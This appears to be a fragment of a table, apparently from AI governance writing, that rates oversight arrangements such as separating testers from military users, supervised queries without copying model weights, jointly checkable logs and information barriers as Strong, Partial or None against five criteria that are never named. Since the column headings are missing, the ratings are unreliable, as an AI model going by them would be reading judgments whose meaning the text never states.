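| Testers separate from military users | Partial | Partial | None | None | None |
| Intermediary that keeps its working papers | Strong | Partial | None | Partial | None |
| Overseers in several branches | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Purpose limit in law | Partial | Partial | None | Partial | None |
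| Written confidentiality terms | Partial | Partial | None | Partial | None |
| Public notice, court review and congressional override | None | None | Partial | Partial | None |
| Supervised queries, with no copy of the weights | Strong | None | None | None | None |
| Logs that both sides can check | Partial | Partial | None | Partial | None |
| Information barrier with one answer per company | Strong | None | None | None | None |
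| Information barrier with one answer for the whole industry | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
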